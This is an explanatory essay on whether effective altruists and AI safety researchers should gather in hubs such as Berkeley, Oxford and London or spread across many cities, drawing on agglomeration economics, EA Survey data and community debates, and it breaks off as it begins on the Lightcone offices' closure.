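# Concentrating or spreading out: the debate over hubs in effective altruism and AI safety

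## What is a hub, and what is the disagreement about?

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, using evidence and careful reasoning to decide how. They fund global health charities, campaign for farmed animals and work to lower the risk of catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The rationalist community, which overlaps with both, grew up around the web forum LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members try to reason better, often with tools from probability theory and psychology, and many of them think AI threatens humanity's survival.

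People in all three groups have argued for years about whether to gather in a few places, chiefly Berkeley, Oxford and London, or to build communities in many cities.

### How Oxford and the Bay Area became centres

Effective altruism began in Oxford without anyone comparing candidate cities, since Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the philosophers who did most to start the movement, already worked there. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* begins in Oxford in 2009 with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, followed in 2011, and then the Centre for Effective Altruism as an umbrella for the two. The founders coined the term "effective altruism" while setting up the Centre. The Future of Humanity Institute, a university research group that studied threats to human survival, was also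 in Oxford.

*An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* (2022), by two local community members, ES and Vaidehi, attributes the San Francisco Bay Area's importance to "founders' effects", meaning that several early organisations were based there. A reader objected that most of those organisations had started elsewhere and moved to be near their funders, and suggested "funders' effects" as a better name. The guide now lists both.

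The record mostly supports the reader. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that now works on the dangers of advanced AI, moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, according to LessWrong's wiki page *The SF Bay Area* (2020). MIRI was then called the Singularity Institute, and its announcement gave better contact with donors as a reason for the move. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best ones to donors, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. There it shared an office with Good Ventures, a foundation that had started giving to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2011. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, is an exception because it started in the Bay Area.

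The AI companies gave people a second reason to come, and for AI safety it is probably now the bigger one. MIRI arrived a decade before OpenAI existed. By 2022, though, OpenAI and Anthropic both had offices in San Francisco, and ES and Vaidehi described Berkeley, across the bay, as a centre for technical research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The reader who corrected them on the history also said that someone starting from scratch would have good reason to put AI safety organisations in the region, because so much of the world's leading AI development happens there.

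Organisations have also moved between the two centres or kept offices in both. The Centre for Effective Altruism opened a permanent Berkeley office in 2017 and kept its Oxford one. 80,000 Hours moved to the Bay Area in 2016 and 2017, returned to the United Kingdom in 2019, and now has its headquarters in London.

### What makes a place a hub

A hub here means a place where enough effective altruists or AI safety researchers live and work that others move there to be near them. Many cities have a monthly meetup but are not hubs. In a 2020 debate on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that dozens of places have meetups, and that the Bay Area stands out because it has jobs at organisations close to the community. The commenter added that newcomers often found it harder to make connections there than they had expected, since many gatherings were closed to the public.

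The definition is partly circular because people come to a hub for the other people there. This also makes hubs hard to start. A place has critical mass when it has enough people to attract newcomers without outside help. Until then, somebody has to keep paying or persuading people to come.

Economists' general explanation for why people gather in hubs is that being near others in the same line of work has benefits, which they call agglomeration gains. Duranton and Puga (2003), in *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*, sort the mechanisms behind these gains into three kinds.

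- **Sharing.** Some useful things are too expensive for one person and cannot shrink to fit. Duranton and Puga's example is an ice hockey rink. A thousand people can share one rink, but nobody can build each of them a rink at a thousandth of the size. In Berkeley the equivalent is a shared office with meals, meeting rooms and a steady supply of colleagues.
- **Matching.** A nurse who specialises in premature babies may find one suitable employer in a small town and half a dozen in a large city, and each of those hospitals can choose among more nurses. Both sides are more likely to find a partner, and the partner is more likely to be a good one. An AI safety group that needs an unusual kind of engineer has the same problem as the hospital.
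- **Learning.** A young cook on a street full of restaurants picks up techniques by eating next door and talking to other cooks after closing time. Researchers do much the same over lunch, and may hear that an approach has failed months before anyone writes it up, if anyone ever does.

Duranton and Puga model one form of sharing, in which firms buy specialised inputs from suppliers. Every supplier has a fixed cost, so it needs a certain amount of business to survive. When the local workforce grows, new suppliers open, and the wider choice makes the firms that buy from them more productive. With a suitable choice of units, total output is Y = L^(1+ε), where L is the number of workers and ε is a positive number that is larger when variety matters more to the buyers. If ε is 0.05, an illustrative value, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^1.05, or about 2.07, so each worker produces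 about 3.5 per cent more. This might happen in a hub when it grows large enough to keep a specialist busy, such as an immigration lawyer who knows research visas well.

A bigger hub is not always better. As a hub grows, it gets crowded, and some people end up living too far away to benefit from it. Duranton and Puga treat a city's size as the result of a trade-off between the benefits of proximity and the drawbacks of congestion. In Berkeley, congestion mostly shows up as high rent. ES and Vaidehi estimated that in 2022 a single room within a fifteen-minute walk of the main shared offices cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, and sharing a bedroom was fairly normal for young people.

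Puga (2009), in *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, judged that economists had good models of sharing and matching but did not understand learning in cities deeply enough. That gap matters for a research community, where much of the hoped-for benefit is that people learn from each other. Economists have separately tried to measure how large the gains are in practice.

### "One hub, or many?"

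In 2020 the pandemic made people less tied to their offices, and some rationalists took the chance to ask whether Berkeley was still the right place to be. A LessWrong user called mingyuan opened the discussion that September with *The rationalist community's location problem*. mingyuan wrote that people had been telling the group to move to "Location X" ever since it settled in Berkeley, but had never agreed on what Location X was. Suggestions included Prague, Canada, a castle and wherever the speaker came from.

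Abram Demski asked a more basic question on 4 October, in a short post called *One hub, or many?*. As he saw it, the guiding idea for years had been that good things would happen if enough good people and organisations gathered in the Bay Area. He did not know whether the result had been good or bad overall. He worried about talent drain, in which local groups lose their most active members to a hub, and had heard for years of groups that got much worse or vanished this way. He also worried that concentration makes it harder to get involved, because moving to California for a good conversation in person is much harder than going to a decent meetup in the nearest city.

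One person replied that the answer depends on the goal. People should concentrate in one place if they want to supply MIRI with staff, advance any single organisation as fast as possible, or have a social life made up mostly of other rationalists. But many smaller hubs are better for spreading the ideas, enlarging the movement or finding new uses for its methods, because members scattered across different places meet a wider range of people and problems. The writer thought the community's stated goals were of the second kind, and so found the answer obvious.

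But people can accept the principle and still disagree about which choice each goal favors. For example, a commenter under *The rationalist community's location problem* granted that the Bay Area was a terrible place to live in many ways, and that a community choosing only for its members' happiness would go elsewhere. But the commenter thought the Bay had clear advantages for spreading ideas and getting things done, because a top programmer will more readily accept a job there than in Montevideo or Blackpool, and people promoting effective altruism can get to know professors at Berkeley and Stanford.

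These two writers seem to have different recruits in mind. The programmer is already in demand and will move for the right offer. The other recruit has perhaps read a few blog posts, lives far from California and has no plan to leave. One participant in the 2020 discussion had been in that position. Online talk of Berkeley's internal dramas put them off for years, but a visit to the nearest local group won them over, and they eventually became a meetup organiser. Many such people are non-movers, who could contribute but cannot or will not relocate because of visas, family, money, an established career or preference. A single hub works well for hiring the programmer but poorly for reaching non-movers.

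People also disagree about whether concentrating or spreading out is better for new ideas. The commenter who replied to Demski favored many hubs because varied surroundings produce varied thinking. Another LessWrong commenter argued that a scattered community is well suited to spreading existing methods, but that inventing new ones is hard joint work that goes better in one room. Both views are plausible, and they may apply to different stages of the same work, since a community can find problems in many places and still solve them best together.

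### Three decisions that get mixed up

Much of the argument is hard to follow because people who say "we should be in Berkeley" or "we should spread out" may be answering any of three questions.

One question is where a particular person should live. The replies to Demski show how much the answer varies. One respondent was building a career in scientific research, expected to be around clever people anywhere, got enough from the online forum and disliked the Bay Area's cost of living and fires. Another had been too shy even to comment on LessWrong before moving in with the team that ran it, and credited the community there with a complete change in confidence. Both could be right about their own lives, but an organisation couldn't use either account to decide where to rent an office.

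An organisation choosing a location has to think about donors, hiring and partners. GiveWell explained its reasoning unusually fully in its *Self-evaluation* of early 2013. The staff said that moving to San Francisco let them work more closely with Good Ventures and test a hunch that they could reach more major donors there than in New York. They thought Silicon Valley's rich might be less committed to existing causes, better connected to one another and more comfortable with GiveWell's emphasis on transparency. The staff admitted that there were conceptual arguments on both sides. They chose San Francisco because their network there was already about as strong as the one on the East Coast, and because they stood to gain much more if the hunch was right than they would lose if it was wrong. This argument was sensible for GiveWell in 2013, but it would apply poorly to a group whose work depends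 on civil servants in Washington.

The two kinds of decision can easily be confused. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, written about six weeks after the original post, mingyuan noted two related discussions happening at the same time, one about where rationalists as a whole should live and another inside MIRI about its own working arrangements. A large employer's choice changes the options of everyone who wants to live near its staff, but MIRI could have had good reasons to leave Berkeley that did not apply to anyone else.

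A third question, for funders, is where the next dollar will do the most good. Even if Berkeley is the most productive place in the world for AI safety research, the next $100,000 could achieve more in a city with forty interested people and nobody to organise them. But Berkeley could still be the better choice if proximity brings increasing returns, because one more researcher there would make the existing ones a little more productive, while money spent on a small, distant group may never bring it to critical mass.

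Funders also have reason to count effects that individuals leave out. Someone deciding whether to move from Prague to Berkeley weighs the new job against the rent and the distance from family, but will probably give little weight to the benefit for future colleagues in Berkeley, or to the damage if the Prague group loses its best organiser. A funder who cares about the whole field should count both, and so can reasonably fund a move to a hub, or work outside one, that no individual would choose alone.

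There are fairly few ways to do this. Funders can pay local organisers, which builds up a community where its members already live. By 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism was funding full-time organisers in 20 locations. Funders can also pay for offices, where people share a space and run into each other, but some people are left out when space is short. According to ES and Vaidehi, in the summer of 2022 about 140 people had access to Lightcone, one of Berkeley's two main shared offices for this community, and about 40 worked there in a given week. New applicants were unlikely to get in.

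Fellowships pay people to study or do research for a fixed period, often in a particular city, so they can try a hub before committing to it. A programme that brings many people to one place for weeks or months, usually with a shared office and housing, creates a temporary hub, often called a residency or a season by organisers. Funders can also pay for housing directly, which helps people who couldn't otherwise afford to live in an expensive city. But if the supply of homes is fixed, some of the money goes to landlords through higher rents.

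## How concentrated are effective altruists and AI safety researchers?

The main source on where effective altruists live is the EA Survey, an online questionnaire. Sleegers and Moss (2024), in *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, invited responses from everyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or engaged with its community, "however loosely". Respondents select themselves, and because the movement has no membership list, nobody can check how well they represent it. Even so, the survey is better than any source on where AI safety researchers live.

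### Where effective altruists lived in 2019

The most detailed analysis of cities used the 2019 survey. About 2,500 people took part, and roughly three-quarters named their city. The San Francisco Bay Area had 162 respondents and London had 134. New York came next with 95, then Boston (including Cambridge, Massachusetts) with 66, Oxford with 44, and Washington and Sydney with 43 each. Cambridge in England had 21.

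The survey had 361 respondents in the Bay Area, London, Oxford and Cambridge, England. They made up 19.5 per cent of those who named a city and about 14.5 per cent of everyone who took the survey. A quarter of respondents gave no city. As an estimate of the share of effective altruists living in these places, the higher figure assumes that those who skipped the question were just as likely to live there, while the lower one assumes that none of them did.

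The analysts thought the true share of respondents was somewhere between the two, because people in large hubs were more likely to answer. The form listed the big cities as options, while everyone else had to type theirs in. Respondents in the hubs were also more involved on average, and may have been more willing to fill in every question. Naming a town with only two effective altruists also reveals more about a respondent's identity than naming London does.

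Even the lower figure is high compared with the general population. About 2 per cent of Americans live in the Bay Area, compared with 21.5 per cent of the American respondents who gave a city. London has about 9 per cent of the British population but had 43 per cent of the British respondents, or 64 per cent with Oxford and Cambridge included. This comparison probably exaggerates the pull of the hubs, because effective altruism seems to recruit heavily among graduates and technology workers, many of whom live in these places anyway.

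Half of the respondents who gave a city lived in just 22 cities, and 80 per cent lived in 100. But about 40 per cent lived in cities with fewer than ten respondents, and one in ten was the only respondent from their city.

### Where the most involved people lived

The survey also asked people to rate their own engagement from one to five. Of the 414 who chose the top level and gave a city, 62 lived in the Bay Area, 38 in London, 25 in Oxford and 7 in Cambridge. These four places accounted for 32 per cent of the highly engaged, compared with 19.5 per cent of all respondents who gave a city. Among the highly engaged, Oxford rose to third place and New York, with 14, fell to fifth.

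These are small numbers. Only eight cities had more than ten highly engaged respondents, and Blackpool came eleventh with six, almost certainly because a hotel there housed effective altruists.

The "highly engaged" figure also favours the hubs, because it partly measures where the organisations are. The survey described the top level with examples such as helping to lead an effective altruism group or working at an organisation aligned with the movement. An office manager at 80,000 Hours in London may be no more committed than a civil servant in Lisbon who gives away a fifth of her salary and chose her job for its impact. But the office manager fits the description, while the civil servant may well tick four rather than the top level.

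Membership of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, is another sign of involvement. About 27 per cent of respondents who were members lived in the same four places, which is below 32 per cent but well above 19.5 per cent. The wording of the label may explain some of the gap, but involved people still seem more likely than other effective altruists to live in hubs. Forum membership isn't a neutral measure either, since people who work at these organisations have professional reasons to join.

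### Where does one hub end and another begin?

The Bay Area was the largest hub in 2019 only if London, Oxford and Cambridge count separately. Some effective altruists treat the three as one hub called "Loxbridge", which had 199 respondents compared with the Bay Area's 162, and 70 highly engaged respondents compared with 62.

The case for combining London, Oxford and Cambridge is that the Bay Area covers roughly as much ground as the area between them. But most effective altruists in the Bay Area seem to live in a much smaller part of it, around San Francisco, Berkeley and Oakland. They also had a large Facebook group for the whole region, while organisers in the three English cities mostly advertised events to people in their own city. That makes the Bay Area look more like a single community, although the evidence is largely anecdotal. The analysts suggested a better test would be to ask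 people in each place how often they attend events or visit effective altruists in the others.

Adding cities together can make people look more concentrated than they are. New York, Boston and Washington had 204 respondents between them, slightly more than Loxbridge. But they are about 200 miles apart, and few people would travel that far for a weeknight talk.

Places can also be divided too finely. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that analyses the survey, raised the problem of respondents who enter the name of a suburb in *EAS2018 geographic differences in EA*. Someone in Daly City, which borders San Francisco, might appear to live in a small town far from any community. If many respondents name suburbs, the movement looks more scattered than it is.

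The right boundary depends on what someone wants to know. An organiser needs to know who will come to an evening event, which may mean people from only one side of a city, so Loxbridge is too large a unit. It is a reasonable unit for an employer, who can recruit from everywhere within commuting distance, or from the whole country if people are willing to move.

Density within a city matters for similar reasons. Oxford had a third as many respondents as London but about a sixtieth of the population, or roughly twenty times as many respondents per resident. A newcomer to Oxford is much more likely to meet another effective altruist by chance, and can reach the rest by bicycle. London is better for an organisation that wants a large pool of people to hire from. Figures for whole cities can still be misleading because effective altruists often live near each other, so a few streets in a big city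 may have as high a density of them as a small university town.

### Why were newer members less likely to live in hubs?

The 2019 survey also found that up to half of the earliest people to get involved lived in the Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge, compared with about 10 per cent of the newer cohorts.

The survey recorded where people lived in 2019, not where they lived when they joined, so it doesn't show that the hubs were becoming less attractive. Someone who joined in 2012 had had seven years to finish a degree, find a job at an effective altruist organisation and move to Oxford, while a student who joined in 2018 had had only one. People who live far from other members may also be more likely to drop out of the movement.

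Suppose a cohort starts with 100 people, 10 of them in hubs. Over the next several years, 20 of the other 90 move to a hub, and 40 of the 70 who stay lose interest. That leaves 30 people in hubs and 30 elsewhere, so half of the remaining cohort lives in a hub. These numbers are invented, but they show that the pattern in the survey could have appeared even if every cohort had started with a tenth of its members in hubs.

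Some of the change is probably real. In the early years, few people outside Oxford and the Bay Area had a way to hear about effective altruism, but later many cities had groups. Even so, a hub's share of the movement can fall while the hub gains members every year, if the rest of the movement grows faster.

Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations. The survey's analysts have linked people's answers across years to study their political views, but they could not find about three-quarters of the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data. Those they did find may be unusually settled or committed.

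Later surveys contain some evidence that people move. In 2024, 34 per cent of respondents living in the United Kingdom had come from another country, as had 12 per cent of those in the United States and 62 per cent of those in Switzerland. In 2022, 1.8 per cent of respondents came from India, but less than half that share lived there. These figures leave out moves within a country, such as from Ohio to Berkeley, and don't distinguish people who moved to be near other effective altruists from people who emigrated as children.

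### What changed after 2019

The big hubs have kept roughly the same share of respondents to Rethink Priorities' EA Survey, though London has overtaken the Bay Area. The Bay Area still ranked first in *EA Survey 2020*, but London was ahead in 2022 and in 2024, the most recent survey.

| Survey year | Bay Area | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| 2019 | 6.5–8.8% | 5.3–7.3% | 3.8–5.1% |
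| 2020 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 2022 | 6.2% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 2024 | 5.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

The Bay Area's drop from 9 per cent in 2018 to 6.3 per cent in 2020 may be mostly an artefact of how the share was calculated. The 2018 figure is close to the upper end of the 2019 range, which excludes people who gave no city, while the 2020 figure is close to the lower end, which includes them. If the analysts started including those people in the total, the share could have fallen even if hardly anyone moved.

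The later changes are small enough to be noise. *EA Survey 2022* had 3,567 respondents, and the 2024 survey had 2,078. With a sample of that size, chance alone can shift a figure near 6 per cent by about a percentage point in either direction. London's lead over the Bay Area in 2024 was about 20 people, and one organiser could produce a gap that size by sending the survey link to a London mailing list. For this reason, the analysts warned against reading the yearly figures as growth or decline in particular cities.

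Washington seems to be growing in importance. Its share of respondents has mostly risen since the early surveys, and the analysts thought this might reflect more interest in policy work. It had 3.8 per cent of respondents in both 2022 and 2024, ahead of New York in the later survey. In 2024, about half of the respondents in Washington, about half in London and 72 per cent in Oxford put themselves at the top level of engagement, compared with 24 per cent in the United States as a whole.

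The clearest shift was away from the countries with the most survey respondents, and it may have stopped. Rethink Priorities found that the share of respondents living outside the five most common countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and Canada) rose from 22 per cent in 2018 to 31 per cent in 2020. But the combined share living in the United States and the United Kingdom barely changed between 2022 and 2024, falling from about 49 to 48 per cent.

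One bias in these surveys may cause them to undercount people in hubs. Local groups pass the survey on to their members, and people in hubs are less likely to belong to one. In 2024, 22 per cent of American respondents and 26 per cent of British ones said they were members of a local group, compared with 40 to 80 per cent in many other countries. Membership was low in both the Bay Area and London. Someone in Berkeley who sees other effective altruists at work every day has less need of a monthly meetup, and so may never get the reminder to fill in the survey. Nobody knows whether this is enough to cancel out the biases that overcount people in hubs.

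### Where are the AI safety researchers?

There is no good public census of AI safety researchers by city. The EA Survey can't substitute for one, since many of its respondents work on other problems and many AI safety researchers don't consider themselves effective altruists.

According to a rough 2025 count, the AI safety field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. The count was based on a list of 115 entries, mostly organisations, with staff numbers estimated from their websites. The list did not include cities, which are hard to add afterwards. For example, it has 40 technical staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, but both companies employ people in London and the Bay Area.

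The staff numbers can be far off. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical safety staff at about 18, but the list had 10. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on risks from very advanced AI. The list also missed many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety research without calling it that.

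Which cities look important can depend on who is counted. The largest non-technical entry on the list is the European AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator, which has 50 people in Brussels, a city that people in the field rarely mention as a hub. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, a LessWrong post, places most AI safety talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, and gives honourable mentions to Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. This is probably a fair picture of where people in the community know each other to be, but it is based on impressions rather than a count. The post also lists San Francisco and Berkeley separately, while the EA Survey combines them.

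Published papers show where researchers with no ties to the community work, though only by country. According to *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a project that tracks research around the world, American institutions had produced the most AI safety research by the end of 2023, followed by those in China, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada. China has no city on the LessWrong list. Paper counts miss work that companies don't publish, much of which would be in the Bay Area and London.

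Local groups are even more widely spread. *Communities* (2026), a directory on AISafety.com, includes groups in Tokyo, Buenos Aires, Moscow and Melbourne. It also lists a national network for the Netherlands and separate groups in Groningen, Eindhoven and Delft. The directory is good for finding people to meet, but it gives little evidence of where researchers work, because a student reading club and a shared office each get one entry.

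Training programmes could in principle track where their graduates work. MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 new researchers with mentors in each cohort, asked its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 where they were working. Only 123 replied, and successful alumni who had stayed in touch were more likely to reply. Even a complete survey would over-represent the hubs, because the programme brings people there. Its autumn 2026 fellowship is in Berkeley and London, and provides housing, office space and, for the Berkeley office, help with immigration.

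The closest thing to a count by city is a tally of job adverts. In *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, a LessWrong discussion, someone filtered the 80,000 Hours job board for AI safety and policy roles and found 112, of which 61 were in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 elsewhere or remote. More than two-thirds were therefore in those two cities. The tally is from before mid-2024, when the field was smaller. It also measures hiring, so it gives more weight to fast-growing organisations, which post more adverts. Some of the jobs may have gone to people living elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which preferred its summer fellows to work from London, said in the same discussion that it considered people who couldn't relocate and had taken one fully remote fellow the year before.

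Paid AI safety work is probably more concentrated than effective altruism. The gap between two-thirds of job adverts and a third of highly engaged effective altruists is large, and safety researchers have a reason to be in San Francisco, near the leading AI companies, that people working on malaria don't. But the first figure counts adverts and the second counts people, and nobody has counted safety researchers well enough to say how much more concentrated they are.

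## What is the case for gathering in one place?

The Bay Area became a hub because organisations followed donors and people followed jobs. The fullest argument for keeping it that way came in November 2020 in mingyuan's *Location Discussion Takeaways*, which recommended that both MIRI, where mingyuan worked, and the wider rationalist community stay. mingyuan recommended this despite probably disliking life in the Bay Area more than most members did, and would have moved everyone to Oxford if given a magic wand.

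The main worry was that a move would destroy a community that had taken years to build. mingyuan estimated that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic, based on a count of about 38 group houses and the assumptions that each housed five people and that half the community lived in group houses. Whenever people mapped everyone's friendships and working ties for fun, they got one connected network, so no group could leave without disrupting the rest. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suspected that the rationalist community would barely exist without the Berkeley hub. mingyuan was less sure, because groups in other cities might have been stronger if they had not lost talented people to Berkeley.

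This is a good reason to be careful about breaking up a hub, but it doesn't show that anyone should build one or move to one. Those choices make sense only if people gain something from living near each other.

### Jobs, projects and friends

mingyuan and Habryka had each worked at four different rationalist or effective altruist organisations, and not the same four. mingyuan thought this was possible only because the area had a critical mass of people. Someone who can change jobs without moving house can leave a bad fit sooner, and the next employer can ask mutual friends what the person is like to work with. Economists would call this better matching.

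Vaniver, a LessWrong user who had moved to the Bay Area to work for MIRI, replied that without one dominant hub, people might still have changed jobs, but by moving to another city. That would be harder for anyone with a partner's career or a child's school to consider. However, this evidence comes from only two people's careers, and both people stayed in the hub.

The Bay Area also has many well-paid jobs outside the community, especially for programmers, so an employee who falls out with a community organisation can find other work and keep the same friends. mingyuan worried that if MIRI moved somewhere rural, its staff would have nothing else nearby, and leaving would be frightening. But one commenter already felt that way about Berkeley, finding the local politics so left-wing that rationalists seemed the only people to talk to openly. Others suggested looking for company in university,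 start-up and programming circles, which are little help to someone who is older and doesn't code. The outside jobs come from the size of the local economy, so London and New York offer them too.

A hub can also help people start projects. mingyuan's example was LessWrong 2.0, the relaunch of the forum after years of decline. Habryka thought he would very probably not have started it if he hadn't known Vaniver socially, and he had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality were there. If he was right, this is a strong example, because people all over the world use the forum, most of whom will never live in Berkeley.

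Vaniver remembered it differently. He had laid the groundwork while living in Austin, and suspected that he still cared about the forum partly because he didn't have a busy local community to replace it. He met people in person at reunions and winter solstice celebrations, which he flew to. Habryka firmed up his decision at a house party around New Year 2017, a few months after Vaniver had moved. By then, living in the same city made it easy to meet the people whose support they needed, although Vaniver couldn't say whether video calls would have worked.

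His account suggests that occasional visits were enough to get the idea started and that living nearby helped to carry it out. mingyuan suspected there were other stories like this one, but didn't feel confident telling any of them.

Another argument for hubs is that people who find close friends and partners there are likely to be happier and more settled, and so to work better and stay longer. But an AI safety worker in Serbia, commenting on *Moving to a hub, getting older, and heading home*, thought that living near family and away from a hub protected people from burnout. Someone whose friends and income all come from effective altruism may find it hard to stop working, because failing at the job could mean losing both.

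### Funders, AI companies and unpublished information

In 2020 Vaniver expected OpenAI to stay in the Bay Area even if the rationalists left, and thought Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, probably would too. Anyone who left would then be farther from both.

Being near a funder helps an applicant, because a grant-maker who has talked to someone several times can judge them better than one who has only read their proposal. But much of this gain may be other applicants' loss. Suppose a funder has $100,000 to give and two equally good applicants, one in Berkeley and one in Warsaw. If the Berkeley applicant gets the grant because they met the funder at a dinner, moving to Berkeley helped that applicant but not the field. The field benefits when meeting people helps funders choose better projects, or when it brings in donors who would otherwise have given elsewhere,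 as GiveWell hoped when it moved to San Francisco.

Safety researchers are more useful to the field when they live near the AI companies. Safety research has little effect if the people building the systems never hear of it, and researchers outside the companies can waste months on a problem that staff inside have already solved or no longer have. At one event at Constellation, a shared AI safety office in Berkeley, the speakers came from Anthropic, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Researchers who live nearby can go to such events on an ordinary working day. The institute is based in London, though, so people can take part without living in Berkeley.

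The companies can also influence the researchers. Habryka came to believe that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the world might be better off without them. He also suspected that some research was called safety research mainly to win approval among effective altruists, who were socially close to many leading AI developers. If he is right, more contact could make safety researchers less willing to oppose the companies. Nobody has measured this, and Berkeley can't be the whole cause, since DeepMind began in London.

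Outside evaluation could give more people a reason to live near the AI companies. Evaluators can run many tests remotely, but those who work in a company's offices, with access to unreleased models and the staff who built them, have to live within commuting distance. If companies take on many such evaluators, the Bay Area's advantage will grow, but mainly for those evaluators. Access depends on an agreement with the company, so a researcher who moves to Berkeley without one won't gain access to the models. Evaluators also have a reason to keep some distance from the staff, because it is harder to write a damning report about a model built by people they live with.

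People in hubs also hear unpublished information. 80,000 Hours' *How to network towards a more fulfilling career* describes how personal contacts provide current information about jobs and fields, including vacancies that employers never advertise. In *Moving to a hub, getting older, and heading home*, Elliot describes spending six months in Oxford and four years in London. When he had to interview six organisations that advise donors, he already had a good friend at each.

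But a hub can make people elsewhere worse informed. A team that has told everyone nearby about a failed experiment may feel less need to write it up, and a researcher in Toronto may then repeat it. If the team wouldn't have written it up anyway, people elsewhere are no worse off. Vaniver wanted organisations to put more of their thinking into lasting public documents, which would help newcomers catch up wherever they lived.

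### Should people move, or just visit?

*All the evidence-based advice we found on how to be more successful*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, tells readers to consider moving to the hub of their industry, especially if they are ambitious and early in their careers. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, first wrote the guide in 2017 and reposted it in August 2025.

Todd's main statistic is about the world's ten largest urban economic regions, which in 2008 had 6.5 per cent of the world's population but produced 57 per cent of patented innovations and had 53 per cent of the most cited scientists. He took this to suggest that people there were about eight times as productive as the average person, in innovation and economic output.

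That number is weak evidence of what anyone would gain by moving. The average person in the world is much poorer than the average Londoner and much less likely to work in a laboratory, so the gap would be huge even if moving from Leeds to London made no difference. The regions are also enormous. One runs from Boston to Washington, so a researcher in Philadelphia already lives in it. Economists estimate the gains from clustering with better methods, which try to separate the effect of a place from the kind of people who live there.

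Todd was more careful about the drawbacks of moving. Someone who moves leaves friends and relatives behind, and close relationships may matter more than anything else for a satisfying life. He wrote that 80,000 Hours had moved back from the Bay Area to the United Kingdom in significant part for this reason. He suggested that people who couldn't move permanently could spend a few years in a hub or visit regularly, and that anyone unsure should try living in each place for at least a couple of months.

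80,000 Hours now puts less emphasis on moving. It has made Todd's chapter an appendix in its current career guide, and the main chapter on networking tells readers to find the right community but doesn't suggest changing cities. Its practical advice page, *Meet people*, recommends visiting a hub, ideally during a conference or local meetup, and acknowledges that travel isn't practical for everyone. The page singles out Washington for American policy and Boston for work on biological risks. Suggesting a visit is probably better for a general audience, since a visit costs far less than a move and can show someone whether moving would be worthwhile.

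However, visiting a hub may not be a good substitute for living in one. Elliot guessed that the benefit of each extra month in a hub falls quickly after the first six to twelve, once a person has met most of the people they need to know and built enough trust to work with them remotely. But he found that the benefits of chance conversations mostly disappeared when he left. He returned to Melbourne to be near his family. In July 2026, in the debate under *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, he wrote that he suspected his impact had fallen a lot, even though he still went to one or two conferences a year.

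These observations are consistent if people can make contacts in less than a year but have to stay to keep bumping into them. Apart from missing chance meetings, Elliot also lost out because Melbourne's time zone makes it hard to meet European and American colleagues, and fewer employers will hire there. Someone who left London for Manchester would lose much less.

In the same debate, Zach Stein-Perlman said that living costs are usually small compared with what people gain in hubs by being better informed, more productive and better at choosing priorities, though he noted that he wasn't justifying the view there. He could easily be right about a senior researcher whose work might affect how a company handles a dangerous model, because even a small improvement in that work would be worth more than the extra rent. The argument is much weaker for someone who hasn't yet found a job in the field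 and would be paying that rent from savings.

*To Community Build or Not*, a short post on the EA Forum, divides people in a similar way. It argues that people willing to move should usually go to a hub, since that is quicker than building a community at home, and that more of the people too rooted to leave should consider organising locally. This is sensible advice for individuals, but if everyone followed it, local groups would keep losing talent.

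### How a shared office brings people together

Constellation tries to bring together researchers who might otherwise live in Berkeley for years without meeting. According to an earlier notice from Constellation, more than 100 people used its workspace each week. By mid-2026 its job advert, *Expression of Interest*, put the number at more than 200, from dozens of organisations.

Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* doesn't allow remote participation and expects fellows to be in the office at least three days a week on average. Two people who each come in on three of the five weekdays will always overlap on at least one, and if they choose their days at random, they will overlap on 1.8 days a week on average. Over a three-month fellowship, that comes to more than 20 days in the same building, compared with three evenings at a monthly meetup. The fellowship also pays for housing and travel,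 and it serves free lunch and dinner every weekday, which gives people a reason to sit with someone from another organisation.

Constellation believes it has the strongest and most productive network of AI safety researchers in the world, and points to dozens of past participants in its fellowship who went on to safety jobs at places such as METR, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These claims come from recruitment notices. The fellowship accepts only people who already work full-time on AI safety, many of whom might have found such jobs anyway. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would provide better evidence.

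Most people who benefit don't have to live in Berkeley permanently. Fellowships last three to six months, and hundreds of other researchers come for shorter visits each year. But somebody has to keep the office open all year, and visitors would get less out of it without regular users to meet.

### Why did Lightcone close its offices?

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened Berkeley's other large shared office, the Lightcone Offices, in August 2021 and closed it in March 2023. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace explained why in messages to the people who worked there, and Lightcone later published the messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

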